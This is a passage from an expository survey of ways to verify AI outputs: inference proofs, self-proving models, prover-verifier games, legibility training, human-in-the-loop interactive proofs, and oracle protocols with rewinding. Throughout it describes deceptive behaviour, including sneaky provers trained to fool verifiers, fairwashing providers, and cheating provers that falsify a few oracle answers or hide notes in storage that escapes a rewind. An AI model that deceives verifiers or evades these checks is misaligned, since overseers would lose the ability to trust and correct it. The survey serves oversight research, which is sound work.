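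Their verifier instead picks a random output neuron and recomputes its activation from the neurons that feed into it. It then picks one of those neurons, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input. The server only has to commit to the activations and reveal a few of them, which takes milliseconds instead of the minutes needed for a full proof.

In tests on an image classifier and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, the check never missed a substitute model that behaved very differently from the declared one. It also withstood several attempts to forge activations. But no one has proved that every forgery leaves errors on many paths, so a more ingenious forgery might pass. The server must also reveal some of its activations, so this version does not keep the model secret.

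Sampling whole layers gives a stronger guarantee for each part it covers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests cryptographic proofs of selected layers on models from GPT-2 to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights. If the server falsifies one of that Llama model's 80 layers and the verifier asks for proofs of eight random layers, the verifier has a 10% chance of catching it. The server must also be unable to retry until the selection leaves out the false layer, as a prover can with Fiat–Shamir.

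Another approach compares statistical fingerprints. In TOPLOC, which Solberg describes, the server sends a short summary of its activations, and a verifier that has the model recomputes the activations and checks that they match the summary closely enough. The verifier can also compare tokens. Suppose an honest server's tokens differ from the verifier's at 2% of positions because of rounding, and a cheaper model's differ at 10%. In a reply of 300 tokens, the honest server will have about 6 mismatches and the cheaper model about 30. A verifier that rejects replies with more than 15 mismatches is wrong less than 1% of the time in either case.

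This tolerance allows small changes. If the server runs the right model but replaces five tokens of its choice, the reply usually has about 11 mismatches and passes about 96% of the time. Five tokens are enough to change a dose or an account number. Fingerprints can therefore detect a provider that routinely uses a cheaper model, but they offer little protection against one that alters a particular answer.

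### Faithful execution and correct answers

A valid proof of inference shows that a reply was computed with the committed weights, but the customer still needs to know what those weights are. If the model is public, anyone can download it and recompute Sable's commitment. If it is secret, customers can tell only that the provider has not switched models since making the commitment. Anchuri and colleagues mention a fraud called *fairwashing*, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model but uses a biased one for its customers. To prevent this, the proofs for auditors and customers must refer to the same commitment.

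In *zkLLMPoT*, the provider commits to a model's weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the provider cannot tailor the model to the test. The provider then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. For 512 tokens, proving takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, based on the summed times measured for the main operations. Verification takes less than half a second. The number of training steps doesn't affect these times, because the proof covers only the finished model.

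Such a score is better evidence of the quality of a model's answers than a proof of faithful execution is. By the usual spot-checking arithmetic, if the model correctly answers all 459 questions drawn at random from those customers ask, the auditor can be 99% confident that it gets fewer than 1% of such questions wrong. This does not show that any particular answer is right, or rule out harmful behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase. *zkLLMPoT* warns against treating a proven score as a general guarantee of safety. The score is also only as reliable as the auditor's answer key, so the method only works for questions the auditor can mark.

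## Training neural networks to prove their answers

Neither a proof of inference nor a good test score shows that a particular answer is right. One remedy is to train the model to prove each answer to a verifier.

### Self-proving models

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts with a verifier that people have written and proved sound. A *self-proving model* answers a question and then replies to the verifier's queries about the answer. The model's *verifiability* is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a question drawn from a fixed distribution.

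Soundness holds for every question and every prover, including a model trained to deceive this particular verifier, while verifiability is only an average over questions. A model with a verifiability of 95% may fail on every question of some rare type, but the user will notice because the verifier rejects. If the verifier's soundness error is s, a model with verifiability β answers correctly with probability at least β − s. High accuracy does not guarantee high verifiability, since a model can be right without being able to prove it.

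Amit and colleagues tested this with greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, the model supplies the integers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Every common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so none can be larger than 6. If the model answered 12, the check would fail because 12 does not divide 30. If it answered 3, no pair of integers would pass, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. The soundness error is therefore zero. The verifier sends no queries, so the proof is an ordinary certificate.

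In *transcript learning*, the model learns to imitate conversations that the verifier has accepted. Training raises the probability that the model gives exactly the recorded replies. The verifier may accept other replies too, so this probability is a lower bound on verifiability. Amit and colleagues also bound the number of transcripts needed, under assumptions that real neural networks don't satisfy. The bound grows with the square of the length of the prover's messages.

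If the protocol is doubly efficient, the trainer can produce transcripts by running the honest prover. Otherwise, the trainer may be able to work backwards from the proof. For example, a proof that p is prime can use the prime factors of p − 1, which are hard to find when p is large. But the trainer can multiply some chosen primes together, add 1, and keep the result as p if it is prime. The model may then learn the quirks of this procedure instead of a general skill.

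*Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* needs no transcripts. The trainer runs the verifier on the model's own attempts and adjusts the model only when the verifier accepts. This requires a model that already succeeds sometimes, so Amit and colleagues begin with transcript learning.

They trained a small language model with 6.3 million weights on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

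| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After learning from plain transcripts, the model gets nearly every answer right but fails to give a valid proof for more than a third of them. Training on verifier feedback improves this slowly, taking four million iterations compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the share of answers proved before feedback as 60.3% in one place and 40% in another. Showing the model the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the two numbers by repeated division, works much better. The model also proves answers for pairs that need more steps than it saw in training, so it is doing more than copying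 those steps.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but not that the proofs save work, since a verifier can easily run Euclid's algorithm itself. Each task also needs its own model. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is now common, as an implementation of their second method. The reward there often comes from comparing the final answer with a known one, which can make the model more accurate but gives its users no proof to check.

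### Learning the verifier as well

For many tasks, nobody can write down a sound verifier. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues proposed training one. Two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, play a game about yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, and the prover earns reward for getting the verifier to say "yes", even when that is wrong. Their rewards conflict only when the correct answer is "no".

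The outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. Suppose half of the correct answers are "yes", and the prover's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any information in the prover's messages. If the messages let the verifier give "yes" a probability of 90% when "yes" is correct and 10% when it is wrong, the prover's average penalty is 1.20. If the messages contain no information, the verifier stays at 50% and the penalty is only 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending useless messages, a strategy that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

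If the verifier commits to a strategy first, it can choose a sound check. The prover then gains nothing by arguing for false claims, so its best strategy is to give valid proofs of true ones. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier has some strategy that never errs, the equilibria of this game are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The verifier must also commit before it receives the question. Otherwise, in their idealised game, it could choose the strategy "always say yes" for a question whose answer is "yes", and never learn to check anything.

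When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a sound protocol is still an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it, since neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. Anil and colleagues trained their networks on this version anyway because it is easier to optimise.

In the main experiment by Anil and colleagues, the verifier had to find the colour of a small plus sign in a 10 × 10 image of red and blue squares. It could see only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. The verifier could have reached high accuracy in training by recognising how the prover behaves when its claim is false, without learning to check the claim. So they froze the verifier and trained the prover further against it. They also used an optimiser to search for messages that would fool it. The verifier rejected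 every false claim from the stronger prover and about 99% of those supported by optimised messages. A verifier trained with an always-helpful prover accepted every false claim.

### Hostile provers and the answer "not sure"

In the *Merlin-Arthur classifiers* of Wäldchen, Sharma, Zimmer and Pokutta, the verifier trains with a helpful prover and a hostile one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes the set-up. One prover, chosen at random, shows the verifier a feature of an image, such as a small patch. The verifier isn't told which prover chose the feature, and either names the class of the image or answers "not sure". The helpful prover's objective is to get the verifier to name the right class, and the hostile prover's is to get it to name a wrong one. The verifier isn't penalised for answering "not sure" when the hostile prover chose the feature.

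Suppose the classes are boats and islands. If the verifier takes a patch of water as evidence of a boat, the hostile prover can fool it with the water around an island. The verifier learns to answer "not sure" when shown water, so the helpful prover has to show a sail instead. The patches that still convince the verifier therefore distinguish the classes, which makes them useful explanations of its decisions. But this depends on how well the hostile prover finds misleading patches.

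### Longer conversations

Hammond and Adam-Day object that the equivalence proved by Anil and colleagues requires a verifier that never makes a mistake, so it covers only problems in NP. They argue that once small errors are allowed, the verifier that is best on average need not be sound. For example, a verifier that is right about 99.9% of questions and accepts false claims about the rest has an average error of 0.1% but a soundness error of 100%.

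They therefore defined a game with several rounds of questions in which each side's score depends on the verifier's worst errors. The approximate equilibria of this game, with the verifier committing first, are exactly the valid interactive proofs. They compare it with other designs by the problems that ideal players could solve:

| Design | Provers | Conversation | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
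| Prover-verifier game of 2021 | one | one message | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | one helpful, one hostile | one feature | MA (like NP, but the verifier can toss coins) |
| Debate | two opponents | many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | one | many rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | two, kept apart | many rounds | NEXP |

The last column applies to verifiers with any polynomial-time strategy and provers with any strategy, not to trained networks. Training on examples also can't measure the worst error over all questions. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest an extra network that searches for the hardest questions, but in their experiments they trained on average performance.

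One experiment used 10,000 graphs with about ten vertices each. The verifier had to decide whether two graphs were isomorphic, but its network had too few layers to tell all the pairs apart alone. With one prover and several rounds, it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. It could pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for the matching vertex in the other, which is simpler than the hidden-coin protocol for non-isomorphism. The other designs brought no improvement. In the 2021 game the verifier can't ask questions, and with two provers this strategy was harder to learn. The prover helped most when the verifier was too weak to solve the task alone but strong enough to use the answers.

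For a more realistic test, they collected correct Python solutions to programming problems and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into half of them. The median change was seven characters. A GPT-4o prover then discussed each program with a GPT-4o-mini verifier, which had to decide whether the program met its specification. Both models trained on their own successful conversations for eight rounds. Accuracy was about 11% higher with one prover or two cooperating provers than with a verifier trained alone, while debate improved accuracy less. The verifier was wrong in all ten attempts on the fewest programs when it had two cooperating provers.

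But the verifier trained alone was a weak baseline. It began by rejecting most programs, and because it trained only on its correct verdicts, it learned to reject even more. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this, its accuracy rose considerably, while the accuracy of the other designs changed little. So at least part of the 11% came from the training method rather than the provers. The corrected training also reduced consistent errors in every design, and debate then made particularly few.

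### Legible solutions to school mathematics

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea at OpenAI to models from the GPT-4 family. They wanted solutions to be *legible*, meaning that a reader can tell whether they are correct. They first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the model began to solve each problem several ways in one long text, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

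The alternative was a game in rounds. At the start of each round, a small verifier learned to score a mix of half correct and half wrong solutions from the original model and all previous rounds. A much larger prover then trained against this verifier, with a prompt telling it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when helpful and with wrong ones when sneaky. The prover and verifier trained on separate sets of problems.

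The reward prioritized convincing the verifier over being correct. Suppose the helpful prover writes three solutions to a problem. Relative to their average, the verifier scores a correct solution +3, a wrong one +1 and another correct one −4. The rewards are 3, −1 and −1 respectively, so a correct but unconvincing solution gets no more than a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

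Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. Its mistakes were often obvious at first, but later they were confined to a single step, such as an equation that did not match the text of the problem. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they judged them as well as the original model's solutions.

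The model became more legible but less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a final accuracy of 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failures at both extremes.

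Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small verifier were also easier for people to judge. This suggests that a small model can stand in for human readers during training, when collecting their judgements would be too slow. But the contractors who judged the solutions could probably have solved these problems themselves with more time, so the result is only weak evidence about mathematics that is beyond the reader. The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker still. The contractors judged its solutions less accurately over the rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as flawed.

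A legible solution also doesn't have to show how the model found the answer. Kirchner and colleagues consider this acceptable because the reader's task is to check the solution. They suggest letting the model reason freely before it writes a separate proof.

Kim and Lee used separate models for the two tasks. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, and a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions for a small verifier without changing the answer. Their models were much smaller than OpenAI's, with 7 billion weights for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. On a similar set of problems, accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. A single model trained with a method like Kirchner's reached 22.3%.

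Translation therefore removed the legibility tax in this test, but Kim and Lee did not measure whether people found the solutions easier to judge. They also note that the single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its loss of accuracy. The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so 43% of its solutions were wrong, and their usefulness depends on how reliably a reader can spot the errors.

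### Which provers a learned verifier can resist

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same model family as the helpful one. They defend this restriction by saying that the question is whether to trust a model of a certain size, built and trained in a certain way. This is reasonable for a company that controls the prover's training, but the definition offers no protection if someone replaces the prover with a stronger model or optimises it against the verifier for longer.

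Kirchner and colleagues' own attacks show how much the prover's effort matters. They trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers, using three different rewards. Against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the first round. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's power remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fourth round. Kirchner and colleagues say these tests are far from complete and they know no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover. Anil and colleagues also acknowledge that messages that fool their verifier may exist but be hard to find.

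A trained verifier that tosses no coins gives the same score each time it reads the same solution, so repeating the check does not reduce its error as it does in an interactive proof. If the verifier wrongly accepts one in a thousand of a prover's false solutions, a prover that writes 10,000 of them and submits the one with the best score will almost certainly have it accepted. A prover can retry in a similar way under Fiat–Shamir, but there the designer can set a parameter that reliably makes the error small enough, and a trained verifier has no such parameter.

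*Verify to Amplify* (2026) bounds the number of examples needed to learn a verifier that checks, step by step, the reasoning of a limited set of models. The guarantee holds even if the models adapt their steps to the verifier's earlier verdicts, but it requires at least one of them to be good enough at finding correct next steps. Self-proving models instead use a verifier that is proven sound against all provers, but someone has to find such a proof for each task.

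Hammond and Adam-Day accept that the theory's guarantees do not carry over to trained networks, and warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety. They also note that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that it could later use this skill on people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover can generate subtle errors for training models that criticise other models' work.

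### Questioning a language model without training it

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses existing language models without further training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. The verifier accepts, rejects, or challenges the weakest claim, and the prover can then defend its answer or change it. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

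They tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test covering many academic fields:

| Test | Prover | Verifier | Answers accepted unchanged | Correct among these | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5, must challenge at least once | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
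| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, the accepted answers were more often correct than the others in every pairing. Flash-Lite added little, however, because most of the answers it rejected were also correct. On the harder test, the answers Haiku accepted were less often correct than the ones it didn't accept. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. Even the strongest pair had this problem with the 25 engineering questions, where 31% of the accepted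 answers were correct, compared with 56% of the rest.

Sedoc and colleagues suggest treating such a reversal as a warning that the task is beyond the verifier's ability, and say that this signal doesn't require known answers. But comparing the accuracy of accepted and rejected answers requires knowing which answers are right. A user could make this comparison on a sample of questions with known answers before relying on the system, but not on new questions alone.

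A simpler method had higher coverage and accuracy on GPQA Diamond than the dialogue with the stricter Haiku. Sonnet answered each question eight times, and its answer counted as confident only if all eight agreed. This happened on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. Sedoc and colleagues reply that the dialogue needs only three to six calls to a model instead of eight, and that it catches different errors. On 12 questions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times, and the stricter dialogue ended without approval on eight of these questions. On 54% of the questions, Sonnet's eight answers agreed and the dialogue ended in approval, and the answer was correct in 96.3% of these cases.

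The results assume that the prover honestly defends the answer it thinks is best. Sedoc and colleagues say that their method isn't designed to withstand a prover that tries to deceive the verifier.

### People as verifiers

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives guarantees that allow for a person misjudging a model's reply, even after asking a good question. The person makes a series of checks on the model's claim, rejects it if one fails, and accepts it after enough have passed. The guarantees require known limits on how often a check can miss a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly.

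More checks help only if the person can do each one reliably. Suppose a check misses a false claim half the time, and the person makes a mistake in 1% of checks. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 51%, and seven in a row with probability below 1%. If the model always answers adequately, a true claim passes all seven 93% of the time. If the person instead makes a mistake in 10% of checks, it takes ten checks to bring a false claim's chance of passing below 1%, and a true claim is only guaranteed to pass all ten 35% of the time.

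Breaking an argument into small steps may make each check easier. In one example with assumed levels of difficulty, a person can meet the chosen error limits by doing five of Freivalds' checks on a matrix product, but could not multiply the matrices reliably enough with the same total effort. The paper also describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

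The researchers tested their protocol with language models as verifiers, rather than people, on the same two sets of questions that Sedoc and colleagues used. In two further tests they told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. Results from language models do not show how often a human verifier would make a mistake.

The paper reviews earlier studies with people that give reasons for caution. In a fact-checking study, explanations from a language model made people work faster but also led them to accept convincing explanations that were wrong. In other experiments, judges did worse with a single adviser, who was assigned the wrong answer to argue for half the time, than with two advisers who debated. When the single adviser was human, many mistakes arose because the adviser hid the relevant evidence.

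The protocol accepts as evidence only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, so even a persuasive explanation doesn't count. If a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, an organiser can pick one of the schedule's J requirements at random and compare it with the records. If the schedule does have a conflict, this check finds one with probability at least 1/J. When there is only one conflict, this is plain spot-checking, and the organiser would do better to check every requirement once.

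## Checking a computation that depends on human judgement

Suppose a language model writes a contract with 1,000 clauses, and only a lawyer can judge whether a clause is acceptable. Asking the lawyer about every clause and approving the contract if all are acceptable is a well-defined computation, but 1,000 of its steps are the lawyer's judgements. Chen and colleagues use contracts as an example of *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too large for people to check in full. Having a lawyer read a whole contract to produce one training label would be very expensive, so the verifier should need to ask the lawyer only a few questions.

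Theorists model the lawyer as an oracle. This is an idealisation, because an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question and a person may not.

### Where the older protocols break

In the last step of sum-check, the verifier evaluates the formula's polynomial at a random point of the field. If the formula contains an oracle, the verifier needs the oracle's value at a point whose coordinates are not just zeros and ones. Suppose the contract has only four clauses, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the lawyer approves all of them except 10. The multilinear polynomial with these values is 5 at the point (2, 3), where the four answers have weights 2, −3, −4 and 6. If the lawyer had approved clause 10 too, the value would be 1. There is no clause (2, 3) to ask the lawyer about, so the verifier can find the value only by asking about all four clauses. With 30-bit labels, this would take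 about a billion questions.

The layered protocol and PCPs have the same problem, because they turn every step of a computation into equations, and nobody has equations that describe a lawyer's judgement. A prover can still list answers and prove that the output follows from them, but this does not show that the lawyer would give those answers.

The theorem IP = PSPACE therefore does not relativise. Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which argues that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This heuristic led researchers to study debate between two competing provers, which lets a verifier check every PSPACE claim relative to any oracle, provided that one debater argues for the truth. The heuristic matters less for tasks with a complete mathematical check, such as computing greatest common divisors, the task used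 to test self-proving models.

### One wrong answer in a thousand

Suppose a computation asks an oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. A single wrong answer reverses the output. A cheating prover can pick one question at random, claim the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise follow the honest prover's program. Its messages are exactly those an honest prover would send if the oracle had given that answer, so the verifier can detect the cheating only by asking the oracle that question. If it asks ten of the 1,000 questions, it misses the altered answer 99% of the time.

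*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no protocol can avoid this problem in general. The theorem concerns computations that query a random oracle. For every running time t, there is such a computation of about t steps that a verifier cannot check with far fewer than t queries. Longer conversations with the prover do not help. Cryptography does not help either, because the cheating prover needs hardly more computing power than the honest one. The paper also shows that for some claims that a certificate exists, the prover has to send about as many bits as the certificate contains, even if the verifier may make many more queries than the computation does.

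Parts of this were already known. In 1994 Chang and colleagues proved that, relative to a random oracle, some problems in PSPACE have no interactive proof. In 2020 Chiesa and Liu ruled out efficient PCPs and interactive oracle proofs. But these results concerned statistical soundness, so they left open whether a short argument might work against provers with limited computing power.

The theorem relies on a computation whose output can depend on any single oracle answer, and on an oracle whose answers follow no pattern and carry no proof of where they came from. The protocols published in 2026 each change one of these conditions.

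### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues require the computation to be *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If later questions depend on earlier answers, one wrong answer can change the later questions. The definition then counts a later answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the changed question.

For example, a computation could ask 1,000 lawyers whether they approve a contract, and output "yes" if more than half do. If 700 approve, a prover who wants the output "no" has to falsify at least 200 answers. Each random check exposes the prover with probability at least 20%, so 21 checks are enough for 99% confidence.

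Their simplest protocol for robust computations is an argument with four steps:

1. The verifier sends a random hash function.
2. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question with its answer, and sends the root of a hash tree of this record.
3. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that it knows a record with this root, and that the computation asks these questions and produces the claimed output if it receives these answers.
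4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries of the record at random. The prover opens them, and the verifier asks the oracle the same questions.

Step 3 catches a prover who records the true answers but reports the wrong output. If the wrong output does follow from the recorded answers, more than a fraction ε of them must be false. The 2/ε checks in step 4 then all miss the false answers with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 13.6%. For ε = 1%, this takes 200 queries. With 1,375 queries, the probability falls below one in a million, however long the record is.

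If a single wrong answer can change the output, ε is less than one divided by the number of questions. The verifier would then need more queries than the computation makes, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem.

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. These replace the hash tree with an interactive proof of proximity, which treats the record as a large table and samples it. The verifier cannot read the table directly, so the prover supplies the entries. The verifier checks each answer with the oracle, and the layered protocol shows that the questions are correct.

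Checking is harder if later questions depend on earlier answers. Several slightly different records may then be consistent with the computation, and the prover could switch between them to suit the verifier's choices. To prevent this, the prover first sends a checksum of the questions and answers at each level. The checksums come from an error-correcting code, so two different records both close to the same third record never have the same checksum.

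The table below lists the resources needed for a fixed soundness error, ignoring constant and most logarithmic factors. The input has length n, and the computation is a circuit of depth D that includes ℓ questions.

| Setting | Soundness | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | statistical | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D |
| Robust, questions in d levels that depend on earlier levels | statistical | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
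| Robust, any dependence between questions | computational | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |
| Low-degree oracle, no robustness needed | computational | 1 | n | log n |

With a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε = 1%, the term εℓD is a million. The statistical protocols can therefore avoid nearly all the queries, but the verifier's computer still has to take at least as many steps as there were questions. This is still worthwhile if a person has to answer the questions.

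### A contract with one harmful clause

Chen and colleagues defend the robustness assumption by pointing out that people make mistakes. If a few wrong answers could reverse a result, they argue, the result would not mean much. This argument is convincing for a vote among lawyers, but less so for the original contract task.

Suppose 999 of the 1,000 clauses are acceptable and one would ruin the client. The computation should approve the contract only if the lawyer accepts every clause. A dishonest prover then needs to falsify only one answer, and a verifier who asks about 200 different clauses misses it 80% of the time. A looser rule, such as approving the contract if 95% of its clauses are acceptable, would be robust here but would approve the harmful contract.

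Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy can make many tasks robust. One could rephrase each question or ask several people, and take the majority answer. This helps against occasional mistakes, but not against a prover who can choose where to lie. If nine lawyers review each of a contract's 1,000 clauses, the prover can change the majority answer on one clause by falsifying five of the 9,000 answers. That is about 0.06% of the answers, compared with 0.1% when one lawyer reviews each clause. Because the computation tolerates only four wrong answers, 2/ε is 4,500 queries, whereas one lawyer could review the whole contract by answering 1,000.

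For redundancy to help, the harmful clause would have to affect many answers. Each question could be whether the lawyer finds anything harmful in a random half of the contract. About 500 of 1,000 such questions would have the answer "yes". If the verifier rejects the contract when more than a quarter of the answers are "yes", the prover would have to falsify about 250 of them to get it accepted. Checking 17 answers would expose this with 99% probability, but each check means reading 500 clauses, or 8,500 in all. Smaller groups of clauses take less time to read but require proportionally more checks, so the verifier gains nothing over reading the contract once.

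Other tasks may allow better forms of redundancy. Chen and colleagues leave open how to make the idea precise and which realistic oversight tasks are robust. Until someone answers these questions, the protocol is better suited to overall judgements, such as whether most reviewers prefer one report to another, than to searching for a single dangerous detail.

### Oracles that are polynomials

The last protocol in the table does not need robustness. It assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial and that the verifier can query it at any point of the field.

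Suppose the oracle is O(x) = x² + 1 modulo 101 and the computation uses O(3) and O(5), which are 10 and 26. The prover finds a polynomial that gives the questions, G(Z) = 1 + 2Z, so that G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5. The answers then lie on F(Z) = O(G(Z)) = 4Z² + 4Z + 2. The prover commits to both polynomials and uses Kilian's protocol to show that the output follows from the questions and answers they contain.

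The verifier draws a random number, say 7, and the prover opens G(7) = 15 and F(7) = 24. The verifier makes one query, finds that O(15) is 24, and accepts. To claim that the second answer is 27, the prover could commit to 4Z² + 5Z + 1 in place of F. This polynomial also gives the right first answer but differs from F at every point except 1. At 7 it is 30, which doesn't match the 24 returned by the query, so the verifier rejects.

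A lawyer cannot answer such queries, but a database might be able to. Chen and colleagues note that any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. But each value of this polynomial outside the original entries can depend on all of them, so the verifier needs someone trustworthy to compute it. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

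### Rewinding the prover

The hash tree prevents the prover from adapting its record to the verifier's choices. The second prover does the same in multi-prover protocols. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues replaced both with the ability to save and restore the prover's state. An AI model is a program, usually running on a machine its developer controls, so the verifier can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model answers the second question with no memory of the first.

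Restoring a model to an earlier state removes the advantage that a single prover normally has in the clause-variable game. The verifier asks the model for the three values in a random clause, restores the earlier state, and asks for the value of one variable. The restored model has no record of the first question, so it is in the same position as a second prover in another room. In general, a model's answers to all possible questions from one saved state form a fixed table, provided the state includes any random numbers the model uses.

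Rewinding also takes fewer runs than cross-checking two provers. Suppose a verifier makes 100 queries to a proof, with a soundness error of 1/3. If a second prover answers only one of those queries, the general bound on the soundness error rises to about 99.3%, and the verifier needs 2,066 successive runs to bring the bound below one in a million. With rewinding, the error stays at 1/3 and 13 runs are enough.

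Guan and colleagues use this to check robust computations. The prover records the oracle's answers and the values of all other gates in the circuit, and encodes them with an error-correcting code. An interactive oracle proof shows that the result is close to the encoding of a consistent computation with the claimed output. The verifier then picks about 1.8/ε oracle gates at random, recovers the question and answer at each gate from the encoding, and checks the answers with the oracle. To read a symbol of the encoding, the verifier restores the prover to its state when the encoding was complete and requests only that symbol.

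A run can fail in three ways: the verifier may accept an inconsistent computation (with probability at most 1/12), recover a wrong entry from the encoding (at most 1/12), or miss all the false answers (at most 1/6). The soundness error is therefore at most 1/3, with no cryptographic assumption. The verifier has to read the circuit once in advance. After that, its running time depends mainly on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, so the large term εℓD from the earlier table disappears. The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, apart from a term that depends on 1/ε.

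All of this depends on the verifier restoring everything the model can remember. Guan and colleagues warn that soundness fails if a cheating prover has access to storage that the verifier does not rewind. A model that can write to an outside file, or send a message to another running copy of itself, can leave a note about one question and read it before answering the next. As with two provers, a single bit of communication can be enough to break soundness. The verifier therefore has to cut the model off from anything that survives a restore. A customer using a model on someone else's computer cannot enforce this, but a developer running it on an isolated machine may be able to.

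### A test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The oracle was a small classifier that takes only six of an image's nonzero pixels and outputs whether it recognises a given digit. It identifies the right digit from 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation queries the oracle on many random views of one image and outputs whether more than half of the answers support the digit.

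They used 50 images and between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ oracle gates, with one gate for each view. The soundness error was at most 2⁻⁴⁰. The table gives median results for some of the sizes, with the running times of the verifier and prover as multiples of the time needed to evaluate the circuit directly:

| Oracle gates | Verifier's oracle queries | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
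| 2⁸ (256) | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 2¹⁴ (16,384) | 75 | 3.73 µs | 172× | 237× |
| 2²⁰ (1.0 million) | 76 | 238 µs | 3.97× | 64.8× |
| 2²² (4.2 million) | 76 | 953 µs | 1.17× | 60.9× |
| 2²⁴ (16.8 million) | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39× | 59.2× |
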